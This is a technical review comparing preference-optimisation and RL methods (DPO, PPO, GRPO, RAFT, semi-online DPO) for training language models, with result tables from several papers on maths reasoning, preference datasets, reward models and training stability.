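In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained by online RL with rule-based rewards. A month later, in a project called Online-DPO-R1, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested whether iterative DPO could also train a reasoning model with such rewards. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In each round, the latest policy wrote several answers to each problem, a rule scored them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. They also tried RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy on its correct answers only. The model card for RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO* gives the results, in percent.

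| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AMC | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 | 12.9 | 16.4 | 30.2 |
| RAFT | 20.0 | 77.6 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.7 | 76.8 | 62.5 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 47.0 |
| PPO | 43.3 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 51.8 |
| SFT warm-up | 20.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 | 44.4 |
| SFT warm-up, then iterative DPO | 30.0 | 84.4 | 62.5 | 33.5 | 48.4 | 51.8 |

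PPO leads iterative DPO by 4.8 points, but most of that lead comes from five questions on AIME. Without AIME, the averages are 53.9 for PPO and 52.0 for iterative DPO. DPO matched PPO when it started from a fine-tuned model, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning and DPO work well together. But the PPO run did not have this fine-tuning, which alone raised the average by 14.2 points, so the result does not show that the two methods are equal.

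Three of the five researchers later made a more careful comparison. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used the same base model and a collection of about 860,000 problems, and tuned each method's batch sizes and learning rate. They left out AIME because its results were too noisy, and on the other tests they averaged 16 answers per question.

| Method | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | Average |
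|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 76.0 | 31.2 | 39.3 | 48.8 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 |

Iterative DPO came last among the trained models but achieved 87% of PPO's gain over the base model and 77% of GRPO's. It matched PPO on OlympiadBench, and most of its deficit came from Minerva Math. The differences among the online methods are just as large. RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping to RAFT, scored 3.8 points higher than RAFT, about the same as PPO's lead over iterative DPO. A study that compared iterative DPO only with PPO would have reported half the gap of a study that compared it only with GRPO.

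Iterative DPO ran on the software from the earlier project, while the main online runs used another framework, so any difference between the two could affect the comparison. The choice of model is a bigger concern because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, which makes its large gains weak evidence of learning from feedback. Xiong's group repeated the online runs with Llama 3.2 3B, where GRPO averaged 28.4% and PPO 26.9%, up from 13.1%, but reported no iterative DPO result for that model.

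### What GRPO's lead on mathematics does not come from

Xiong and colleagues also tested why GRPO works well by changing Reinforce one step at a time. Their version of Reinforce gave each answer a reward of +1 or −1 with no baseline. When all four answers to a problem were wrong, the update lowered the probability of all four, with no correct answer to reinforce. Dropping these problems produced the largest improvement of any change. Neither dropping problems with only correct answers nor dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, helped much. Reinforce with both kinds of problem removed averaged 56.4%, level with GRPO.

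Much of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce therefore comes from ignoring prompts on which every answer fails. This can't explain its lead over iterative DPO, which also ignores those prompts when it builds pairs from one correct and one incorrect answer.

Credit assignment, or working out which parts of an answer deserve the reward, is another possible explanation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) argues that DPO is poorly suited to reasoning because it evaluates the answer as a whole, when correctness often depends on a few tokens. But basic GRPO has much the same limitation, which *Ockhamareto* sets out to fix, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. GRPO still beat iterative DPO by 7.5 points in Xiong's experiment.

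RAFT++ never trains on wrong answers, yet for roughly the first 100 iterations it learned faster than GRPO, which does. Its answers then became less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong et al. conclude that training on wrong answers helps mainly by keeping the policy exploring. DPO also trains on wrong answers, so including them is not enough, and how the loss uses them may matter more.

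### Results that favour DPO

DPO has beaten GRPO in some recent experiments, but these are less well controlled. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 40.6 after DPO and 34.8 after GRPO, with eight samples per problem in both cases. DPO used 40,000 problems of mixed difficulty, while GRPO used 7,500 easier ones and ran for a single iteration. The paper warns against reading the result as a win over fully tuned online RL.

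Unequal data puts DPO at a disadvantage in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025). The study trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K, but the DPO runs used a stored set of only 1,200 preference pairs. All four sizes also used the same settings, which may not suit every model, according to the paper.

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison, replacing DPO with GRPO in one stage of a system that writes plans for another agent to carry out. With DPO, the agent's success rate was 0.21 and 166 instructions went unsolved. With GRPO, the rate was 0.18 and 175 went unsolved. The paper attributes DPO's lead to the task, which only requires ranking alternative plans for the same instruction. That is plausible, but a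 difference of nine instructions could easily be noise.

Developers can also use the methods in sequence. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) describes a small mathematics model trained first with DPO on curated pairs and then with online RL using a checker. The online stage followed because DPO was limited to a fixed dataset.

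## How much data, reward model, prompts and algorithm each contribute

Ivison and colleagues varied the preference data, algorithm, reward model and prompts one at a time, always starting from Tülu 2 13B. They tested each policy on 11 benchmarks, grouped the results into six categories and averaged the category scores. They concluded that preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used in PPO training.

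The table adds their changes one after another. It also shows the same steps for Llama 3 8B, which they first fine-tuned on Tülu 2's example answers.

| Training | Tülu 2 13B | Change | Llama 3 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 56.8 | – | 61.3 | – |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +4.2 | 64.1 | +2.8 |
| PPO, reward model as large as the policy | 62.2 | +1.2 | 64.9 | +0.8 |
| PPO, 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 | 65.8 | +0.9 |
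| PPO, 70B reward model, more maths and code prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 | 58.9 | −6.9 |

The gain from DPO on UltraFeedback combines the effects of the data and the algorithm, since preference data can only improve a model through some training method. The next two gains are smaller, and the 0.6 points from the 70B reward model barely exceed the gap of 0.5 between the group's two results for the same PPO setup. On Llama 3, that reward model added slightly more than the switch from DPO to PPO. (The paper's text says DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but its results table shows the opposite.)

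### Preference data

The group compared 14 datasets by training Tülu 2 13B on each with DPO. The last column excludes the safety category, and the Chatbot Arena rows show why.

| Dataset | Labels | Pairs | Safety | Average | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 91.8 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
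| AlpacaFarm, human | Human | 9,686 | 90.7 | 56.2 | 49.4 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Synthetic | 19,465 | 89.5 | 56.9 | 50.4 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 91.9 | 56.9 | 49.9 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 90.4 | 56.9 | 50.2 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 91.5 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 90.5 | 57.2 | 50.5 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 92.6 | 57.8 | 50.8 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 92.5 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
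| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 93.1 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 93.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 92.1 | 60.3 | 53.9 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 91.9 | 61.0 | 54.8 |

The averages range from 51.5 to 61.0, but the median is 57.2, only 0.4 points above the SFT model, so most of these datasets did little to raise the average. The two from Chatbot Arena rank lowest because they made the model much less safe, which the group attributes to volunteers preferring more toxic answers. A dislike of refusals could also lower the safety score, because one of the two safety tests checks whether the model refuses harmful requests. Without the safety category, the 2023 Arena dataset ranks fourth of the 14.

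UltraFeedback's lead also depends on how the categories are weighted. TruthfulQA is the only test in the truthfulness category, so it makes up a sixth of the average. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the TruthfulQA score by 12.7 points, which accounts for half of the 4.2-point gain in the average over the SFT model. Factual knowledge scores barely changed with any dataset.

The number of pairs was a poor guide to quality. HelpSteer did about as well as HH-RLHF with a seventeenth of the pairs. How ratings were turned into labels mattered more. UltraFeedback appears twice because GPT-4 rated each answer overall and on separate qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Choosing the better answer by the average of the separate ratings, rather than by the overall rating, raised the score by 0.7 points with the same prompts and answers.

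The strength of the models that wrote the answers seemed to matter little. The group built three 10,000-prompt subsets of UltraFeedback, with answers only from the strongest, middling or weakest models. Policies trained on these subsets averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. The group concluded that correct labels matter more than good answers.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Its experiments started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and used five answers per prompt, graded by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. When the worst answer was always rejected, replacing low-quality chosen answers with the best ones raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% on UltraFeedback prompts. When the best answer was always chosen, the win rate varied only between 33.6% and 36.5% as the quality of the rejected answer changed.

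Improving the chosen answers usually also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones, so the same study varied the two separately. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, but widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The paper's mathematics suggests why. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

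$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If an answer is very rare among the chosen answers but common among the rejected ones, the ratio is already close to zero, so making it more common among the rejected ones changes little. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi = \pi_w$, and the policy imitates the chosen answers. In practice $\beta$ is much smaller. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones becomes about 1,000 times more likely relative to one that is equally common in both. DPO can therefore do more than imitate the chosen answers, but only in directions the pairs indicate.

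The two studies disagree less than they appear to. AlpacaEval 2 is one of three tests in one of Ivison's six categories, so a gain of 8.7 points there adds only about 0.5 to Ivison's overall average. The change that produced this gain raised GSM8K by 0.7 points. In addition, both answers in each pair in the generator experiment came from models of similar strength, so using strong models may have improved the chosen answers but narrowed the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers.

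*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also tested how much of the gain required a preference loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, which was 97% of the gain from DPO on the best and worst answers. The contrast with bad answers helped more on two other tests. Fine-tuning raised the TruthfulQA score by 10.3 points, and DPO raised it by 15.4. Fine-tuning barely changed the IFEval score, while DPO raised it by 3.1 points.

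### PPO and DPO on five datasets

For the comparison of algorithms, Ivison and colleagues used five datasets and cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. PPO had a higher average on all five. These are PPO's scores minus DPO's:

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
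| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

The group reports that PPO's advantage is statistically significant. A paired test on the five averages gives a p-value of about 0.04, but this only shows that PPO's lead is fairly consistent across datasets. The category means are much less consistent.

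Nearly all of PPO's safety gain over DPO comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was 0.2 points lower than DPO's on average. Both methods made the model less safe on Chatbot Arena, where the SFT model had scored 91.8, but PPO lowered the score by about half as much as DPO. In the other five categories, PPO scored an average of 0.9 points lower than DPO on Chatbot Arena.

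Most of PPO's mean lead over DPO in reasoning comes from one dataset, Nectar. Without it, the lead falls from 1.3 points to 0.3, and PPO's deficit in truthfulness shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.1. The coding lead is more consistent, since PPO led on all five datasets. On average, DPO lowered the SFT model's coding score by 1.6 points and PPO raised it by 1.3, so more than half of PPO's coding lead comes from DPO's decline.

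The average instruction-following score hardly changed, but scores on individual tests moved in different directions. PPO was 3.4 points better on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the original AlpacaEval, both of which use GPT-4 as a judge. For the average to stay level, PPO must have done at least about three points worse on IFEval, which measures how reliably a model follows checkable instructions.

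Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to reason step by step on maths and reasoning problems, even without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest this may explain the gain in reasoning. But they give no counts, and their prompts for both reasoning benchmarks included worked examples, which should encourage either model to write out its steps. The difference may matter more in ordinary use, where people rarely supply examples.

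The categories where PPO most outperformed DPO also changed with the base model. On Llama 3, with UltraFeedback and a reward model the same size as the policy, PPO led by 5.6 points in instruction following and 0.3 in coding, so a developer can't assume from the Tülu 2 results that PPO is especially good for code.

Cutting the datasets to equal size had a cost for DPO that is easy to miss. The comparison of 14 datasets includes DPO runs on the full versions, and these beat PPO's runs on the reduced ones:

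| Dataset | DPO, 60,908 pairs | PPO, 60,908 pairs | DPO, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 |

PPO would probably have benefited from more pairs too, so this doesn't show that DPO is the better algorithm. But PPO took about eight times as long to train, and the full datasets were 2.6 to 8.2 times as large as the reduced ones. Where labelled pairs are plentiful, a developer might do better to use the extra time to train DPO on more data.

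### Larger and more accurate reward models

PPO's lead could also depend on the quality of the reward model. The group trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs. They first tested each one on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two stored answers the higher score. They also tested each with best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model generates 16 answers and the reward model picks one. They then used each reward model for PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts.

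| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16, eight tests | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO, 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Increasing the size of the UltraFeedback reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the policy's GSM8K score by five points but its overall average by only 0.6, about 0.4 of which came from GSM8K.

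On GSM8K, PPO achieved roughly half the gain that came from using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, though PPO needs only one answer per problem at test time. The SFT model solved 46.0% of the problems. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, picking the best of 16 answers raised this to 60.5%, while PPO raised it to 53.0%. With the 70B version, the figures were 67.0% and 58.0%.

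The larger reward model was also harder to exploit. With the 13B version, the policy's average score fell sharply under a weaker KL penalty, whereas the 70B version worked better with one. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate, however, rose as the penalty weakened, even while the GSM8K score fell. GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval 2 and had also labelled UltraFeedback. Tuning the penalty on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have led to a worse general policy.

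### Reward model benchmarks and policy quality

Four reward models are too few to establish how well a benchmark predicts the quality of a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more reward models on a harder benchmark, where most questions require picking the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling.

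The link was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the SFT version of the newer Tülu 3 8B with 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that scored about the same, close to the 60.3 of Tülu 3 8B DPO, which had learned from the same preference data. The SFT model scored 54.1 before PPO. The best PPO policy beat the DPO model, but the researchers report the best checkpoint from several settings for each PPO run, which favours PPO.

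Some high-scoring reward models did not help the policy at all. The policy's performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different version of the model than the policy did, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of Tülu, even though both descend from the same base model. It also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the finished model.

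Accuracy predicts so little partly because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly but scores the best answer only 0.03 points above the worst. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy for the shared objective multiplies the odds of the best answer against the worst by $\exp(0.03/0.05)$, or 1.8. A lead of 0.3 would multiply them by about 400, with the same accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) starts from the finding that more accurate reward models do not always produce stronger policies, and identifies the variance of the scores on the policy's own answers as another factor.

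PPO also moves the policy toward high-scoring answers, where reward model errors do the most harm. In simulated experiments by Wen and colleagues, a reward model's accuracy best predicted PPO's results when it was measured on pairs of very good and middling answers. For best-of-n sampling, pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative. They also measured how much of the possible improvement each policy achieved under the gold model. On maths prompts, the rank correlation between this measure and reward model accuracy was 0.61 for best-of-n sampling but only 0.15 for PPO.

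Reward model benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to policy quality in offline training. When Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to label pairs for DPO, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with human votes on the resulting policies. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy, while one with 8 billion produced the second best. Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes better, and the correlation reached 0.80 when the group judged each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. With only nine reward models, however, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96, and the group had tried many other measures.

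Later benchmarks try to close this gap. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that explain their verdicts in writing. The models' accuracy predicted RLHF results poorly, but a score that also counts whether the explanation is sound correlated with those results at 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. This suggests that some reward models choose the right answer for the wrong reason, which policy training then reinforces. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognise individual users' preferences, and reports a higher correlation with both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks have.

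### Prompts without labels

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether PPO benefits from unlabelled prompts that resemble the intended task. They trained policies on prompts from the GSM8K training set, maths prompts from other sources, or 20,000 random UltraFeedback prompts.

With either 70B reward model, the GSM8K prompts brought large gains. The best policy solved 62% of the test problems, compared with 46% for the SFT model. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, both kinds of maths prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. That reward model had probably not learned to score maths answers accurately, so more maths practice meant more training on unreliable scores.

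To train a general-purpose model, the group mixed UltraFeedback with maths and code prompts while keeping the total at 60,908. The average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of the four reward models. UltraFeedback already covers a wide range of tasks, and the extra maths and code displaced some of its prompts for other tasks. On Llama 3, the same change lowered the average by 6.9 points and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The group describes this only as a failure to improve, but such a large drop in a single run suggests that training partly collapsed.

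More recent pipelines select prompts by difficulty as well as by subject. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon in a series of RL stages. They dropped prompts that the policy already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. They generally put stages with reliable rewards, such as maths and code, before those where a model judges the answers, to limit how long the policy could exploit a weak reward. One stage raised the score on a test of precise instruction following from 63.8% to 77.8%. But each stage introduced both new prompts and a new reward, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. Chang and colleagues also say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full ablations.

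### Why the ranking depends on the alternatives

Data appears to matter much more than the algorithm. Across the ten scores in Ivison's comparison of PPO and DPO on five datasets, the choice of dataset accounts for 96% of the variance and the algorithm for less than 3%. Both algorithms also ranked the datasets in the same order, and the scores spread over 6.3 points under each. This is some evidence against the idea that DPO is more sensitive than PPO to the choice of data.

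But these shares depend on the options the group tested. Some of their datasets made the model worse, while both algorithms were established methods they had tuned. Adding another bad dataset would increase the share due to data without changing anything about PPO or DPO. If the only choice of data had been between the two ways of labelling UltraFeedback, the algorithm would have ranked first, because the labelling made a difference of 0.7 points and switching from DPO to PPO on the better version added 1.2 points.

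A badly tuned algorithm would also have changed how these factors rank. Xu's three changes to PPO raised its score on introductory programming problems by 26 points, more than any dataset changed Ivison's average.

The ranking also depends on the test. On maths, Ivison and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO by at most 2.5 points. The 70B reward model added five points on GSM8K, and the best run with targeted prompts scored another four points higher. For a developer who cares only about maths, the reward model and prompts could therefore matter more than the switch to PPO, which reverses the general ranking.

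In practice, the benefit of each option depends on what the developer already uses. A developer training on Chatbot Arena votes could gain more than six points by switching to UltraFeedback. One already using UltraFeedback with averaged ratings would have gained nothing from any of the other 13 datasets, but could still have gained 1.2 points from PPO.

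## How often the training data must be refreshed

When Ivison and colleagues replaced DPO with PPO, they changed both the loss and the source of the answers. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta kept the DPO loss and varied how often the model wrote new answers. One copy of the model, the generator, writes answers while another copy trains on them. After every $s$ updates, the generator receives the trained copy's current weights.

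Training is fully online when the refresh interval $s$ is 1 and offline when $s=\infty$, since the generator then never changes. For intervals in between, the answers are 0 to $s-1$ updates old, which averages 4.5 updates at $s=10$ and 49.5 at $s=100$. Iterative DPO is usually close to offline, since its interval is a whole pass through the dataset.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways stored answers can differ from the policy's own: an initial shift, present when a different model wrote the answers, and a gradual shift as the policy moves away from its starting point. Every run in Lanchantin's experiment learned from the model's own answers, so only the gradual shift varied. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between offline data, which stay fixed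 during training, and off-policy data, which come from something other than the current model. By these definitions, a stored batch of the model's own answers is offline from the start but becomes off-policy only after the first update.

### Results on maths and chat prompts

All the runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The maths runs used a pool of about 261,000 NuminaMath problems, and a program checked the final answers. The scores are percentages, averaged over 50 answers per question.

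| Method | MATH-500 | NuminaMath test | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on MATH-500 and 44% on the NuminaMath test. Refreshing the generator every 100 updates closed the gap, even though each version of the generator answered 6,400 problems before it was replaced.

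The standard error of 1.2 points that the paper reports for online DPO on MATH-500 must be the standard deviation of single evaluations. If it were the error of an average over 50 evaluations, single scores would vary by about 8.5 points, but sampling noise on 500 questions can't exceed about 2.2. The averages are therefore precise to about 0.2 points for these questions. But the 50 repeats don't measure variation between training runs, which could easily explain why $s=100$ scored 1.7 points higher than $s=10$.

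For chat, the group trained for 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the answers. Two GPT-4 versions then judged the policies on AlpacaEval 2, with length control, and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder user requests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
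|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

The paper's table appears to swap the headings of its two middle columns. The order used above fits the type of error bar in each column and the GPT-4o scores that the paper repeats in another table. With the headings corrected, online DPO's average relative improvement over offline DPO is 57.8% on AlpacaEval and 44.4% on Arena-Hard, but the paper's text gives 56.6% and 45.6%.

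Offline DPO achieved at most 46% of online DPO's gain on any of the four measures, and only 24% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge. Semi-online DPO again came close to online DPO, except on Arena-Hard judged by GPT-4o, where $s=10$ scored about seven points lower. An interval of $s=100$ was too unstable to use with the chat settings. One pass through the 1,000 prompts takes about 32 updates, so the generator would have gone through the whole dataset three times before its next refresh.

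The absolute win rates are somewhat suspect. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 62.8% on AlpacaEval after online DPO, while Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 43.5%. But the larger model was still ahead on Arena-Hard and well ahead on MATH-500. Online training probably taught the small model something about which answers these judges rate highly, and the group acknowledges that it may have exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers.

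Refreshing the generator can also increase the variety of the data. In 1,500 updates with 32 prompts each, a run goes through the 1,000 prompts 48 times. If the offline run stored one pair per prompt, it had 1,000 different pairs, while the online run had up to 48,000. Some of the gap on chat could then come from having more pairs instead of fresher ones. Tang and colleagues examined this question by partially shuffling the data from an online run.

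### How much the loss matters when samples are fresh

On maths, online DPO and GRPO finished within a point of each other on all three tests. This is less surprising than it looks, because the settings made the two losses nearly equivalent. In the online DPO run on maths, the reference model received new weights along with the generator. At $s=1$ the policy therefore equals its reference model at every update, both implicit rewards are zero, and the gradient of the DPO loss reduces to

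$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big).$$

The group's version of GRPO subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. If $k$ of $N$ answers are correct, and we ignore the small KL penalty, its gradient is

$$-\frac{k(N-k)}{N}\,\big(\bar g_{+} - \bar g_{-}\big),$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ and $\bar g_{-}$ are the average gradients of the log-probability over the correct and incorrect answers. DPO picks one answer of each kind at random, so on average it pushes the policy in the same direction. What differs is the weight of each problem. With eight answers, GRPO gives a problem with four correct answers 2.3 times the weight of a problem with one, whereas DPO weights them equally. GRPO's gradient is also less noisy because it averages over more answers, but the noise seems to have done little harm. When the group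 trained DPO on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect answer, performance hardly changed.

The number of answers per problem affected accuracy more than the choice of loss function did. GRPO scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with four answers, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. With four answers, it would have trailed online DPO by three points.

Chat is the better test of both the loss and the freshness of the data, because the reference model stayed fixed in every chat run. On maths, it stayed fixed in the offline run but not in the refreshed DPO runs. Online DPO beat GRPO by 3.7 to 7.9 points on three of the chat measures and trailed it by 3.9 on the fourth. It beat offline DPO by 12.2 to 29.9 points. Fresh answers therefore mattered several times as much as the choice between these two losses, at least for one 8-billion-parameter model.

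### Keeping the runs stable

The group used the same learning rate throughout but needed quite different settings for the two kinds of task.

| Setting | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ for DPO | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| $\beta$ for GRPO | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Adam's $\epsilon$ | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-8}$ |
| Gradient clipping threshold | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Reference model | Moves with the generator in semi-online and online DPO | Fixed |
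| Prompts per update | 64 | 32 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 2,048 | 1,024 |

DPO often diverged suddenly. The group traced this to the Adam optimizer, which divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. When gradients are close to zero and $\epsilon$ is tiny, the division turns noise into steps of almost normal size. Raising $\epsilon$ made divergence rarer but slowed learning, which a higher learning rate or clipping threshold can offset.

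On maths, online DPO with a fixed reference model risked a collapse in answer length, especially when the group sped up training. Short answers were more likely to be correct early on, so the policy learned to write shorter and shorter ones until its validation reward fell. Updating the reference model along with the generator prevented this, and answers then grew gradually longer. On chat, by contrast, answers lengthened because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the group chose checkpoints by length-normalised reward.

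On maths, the policy's token choices also became much less varied in every online and semi-online run, with either loss, which is another warning sign. Adding a reward for variety did not reliably fix this. The offline run showed no such decline, but the measurement used answers from the generator, which in that run was still the starting model.

The group also tried adding a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, which other researchers have used to stop DPO from making good answers less likely. It did not help here, and the group note that the chosen answers' log-probabilities had not fallen much in the first place.

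### Fresh answers with different labels

In 2024 Guo and colleagues had already found a large advantage for online DPO, but they changed the source of the labels as well as the refresh interval. Their online runs used online AI feedback, in which another language model labels each fresh pair of answers. The policy was PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three versions of a Google model, and the labeller was PaLM 2-L, the largest. The offline runs used existing datasets with human labels.

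Human raters compared the best online and offline checkpoints. SLiC, like IPO, is a relative of DPO with its own loss function.

| Loss and task | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, TL;DR summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| IPO, TL;DR summaries | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| SLiC, TL;DR summaries | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

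On TL;DR, offline DPO's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving. Online DPO also produced longer answers, but raters still scored its answers higher when Guo's group compared answers of similar length.

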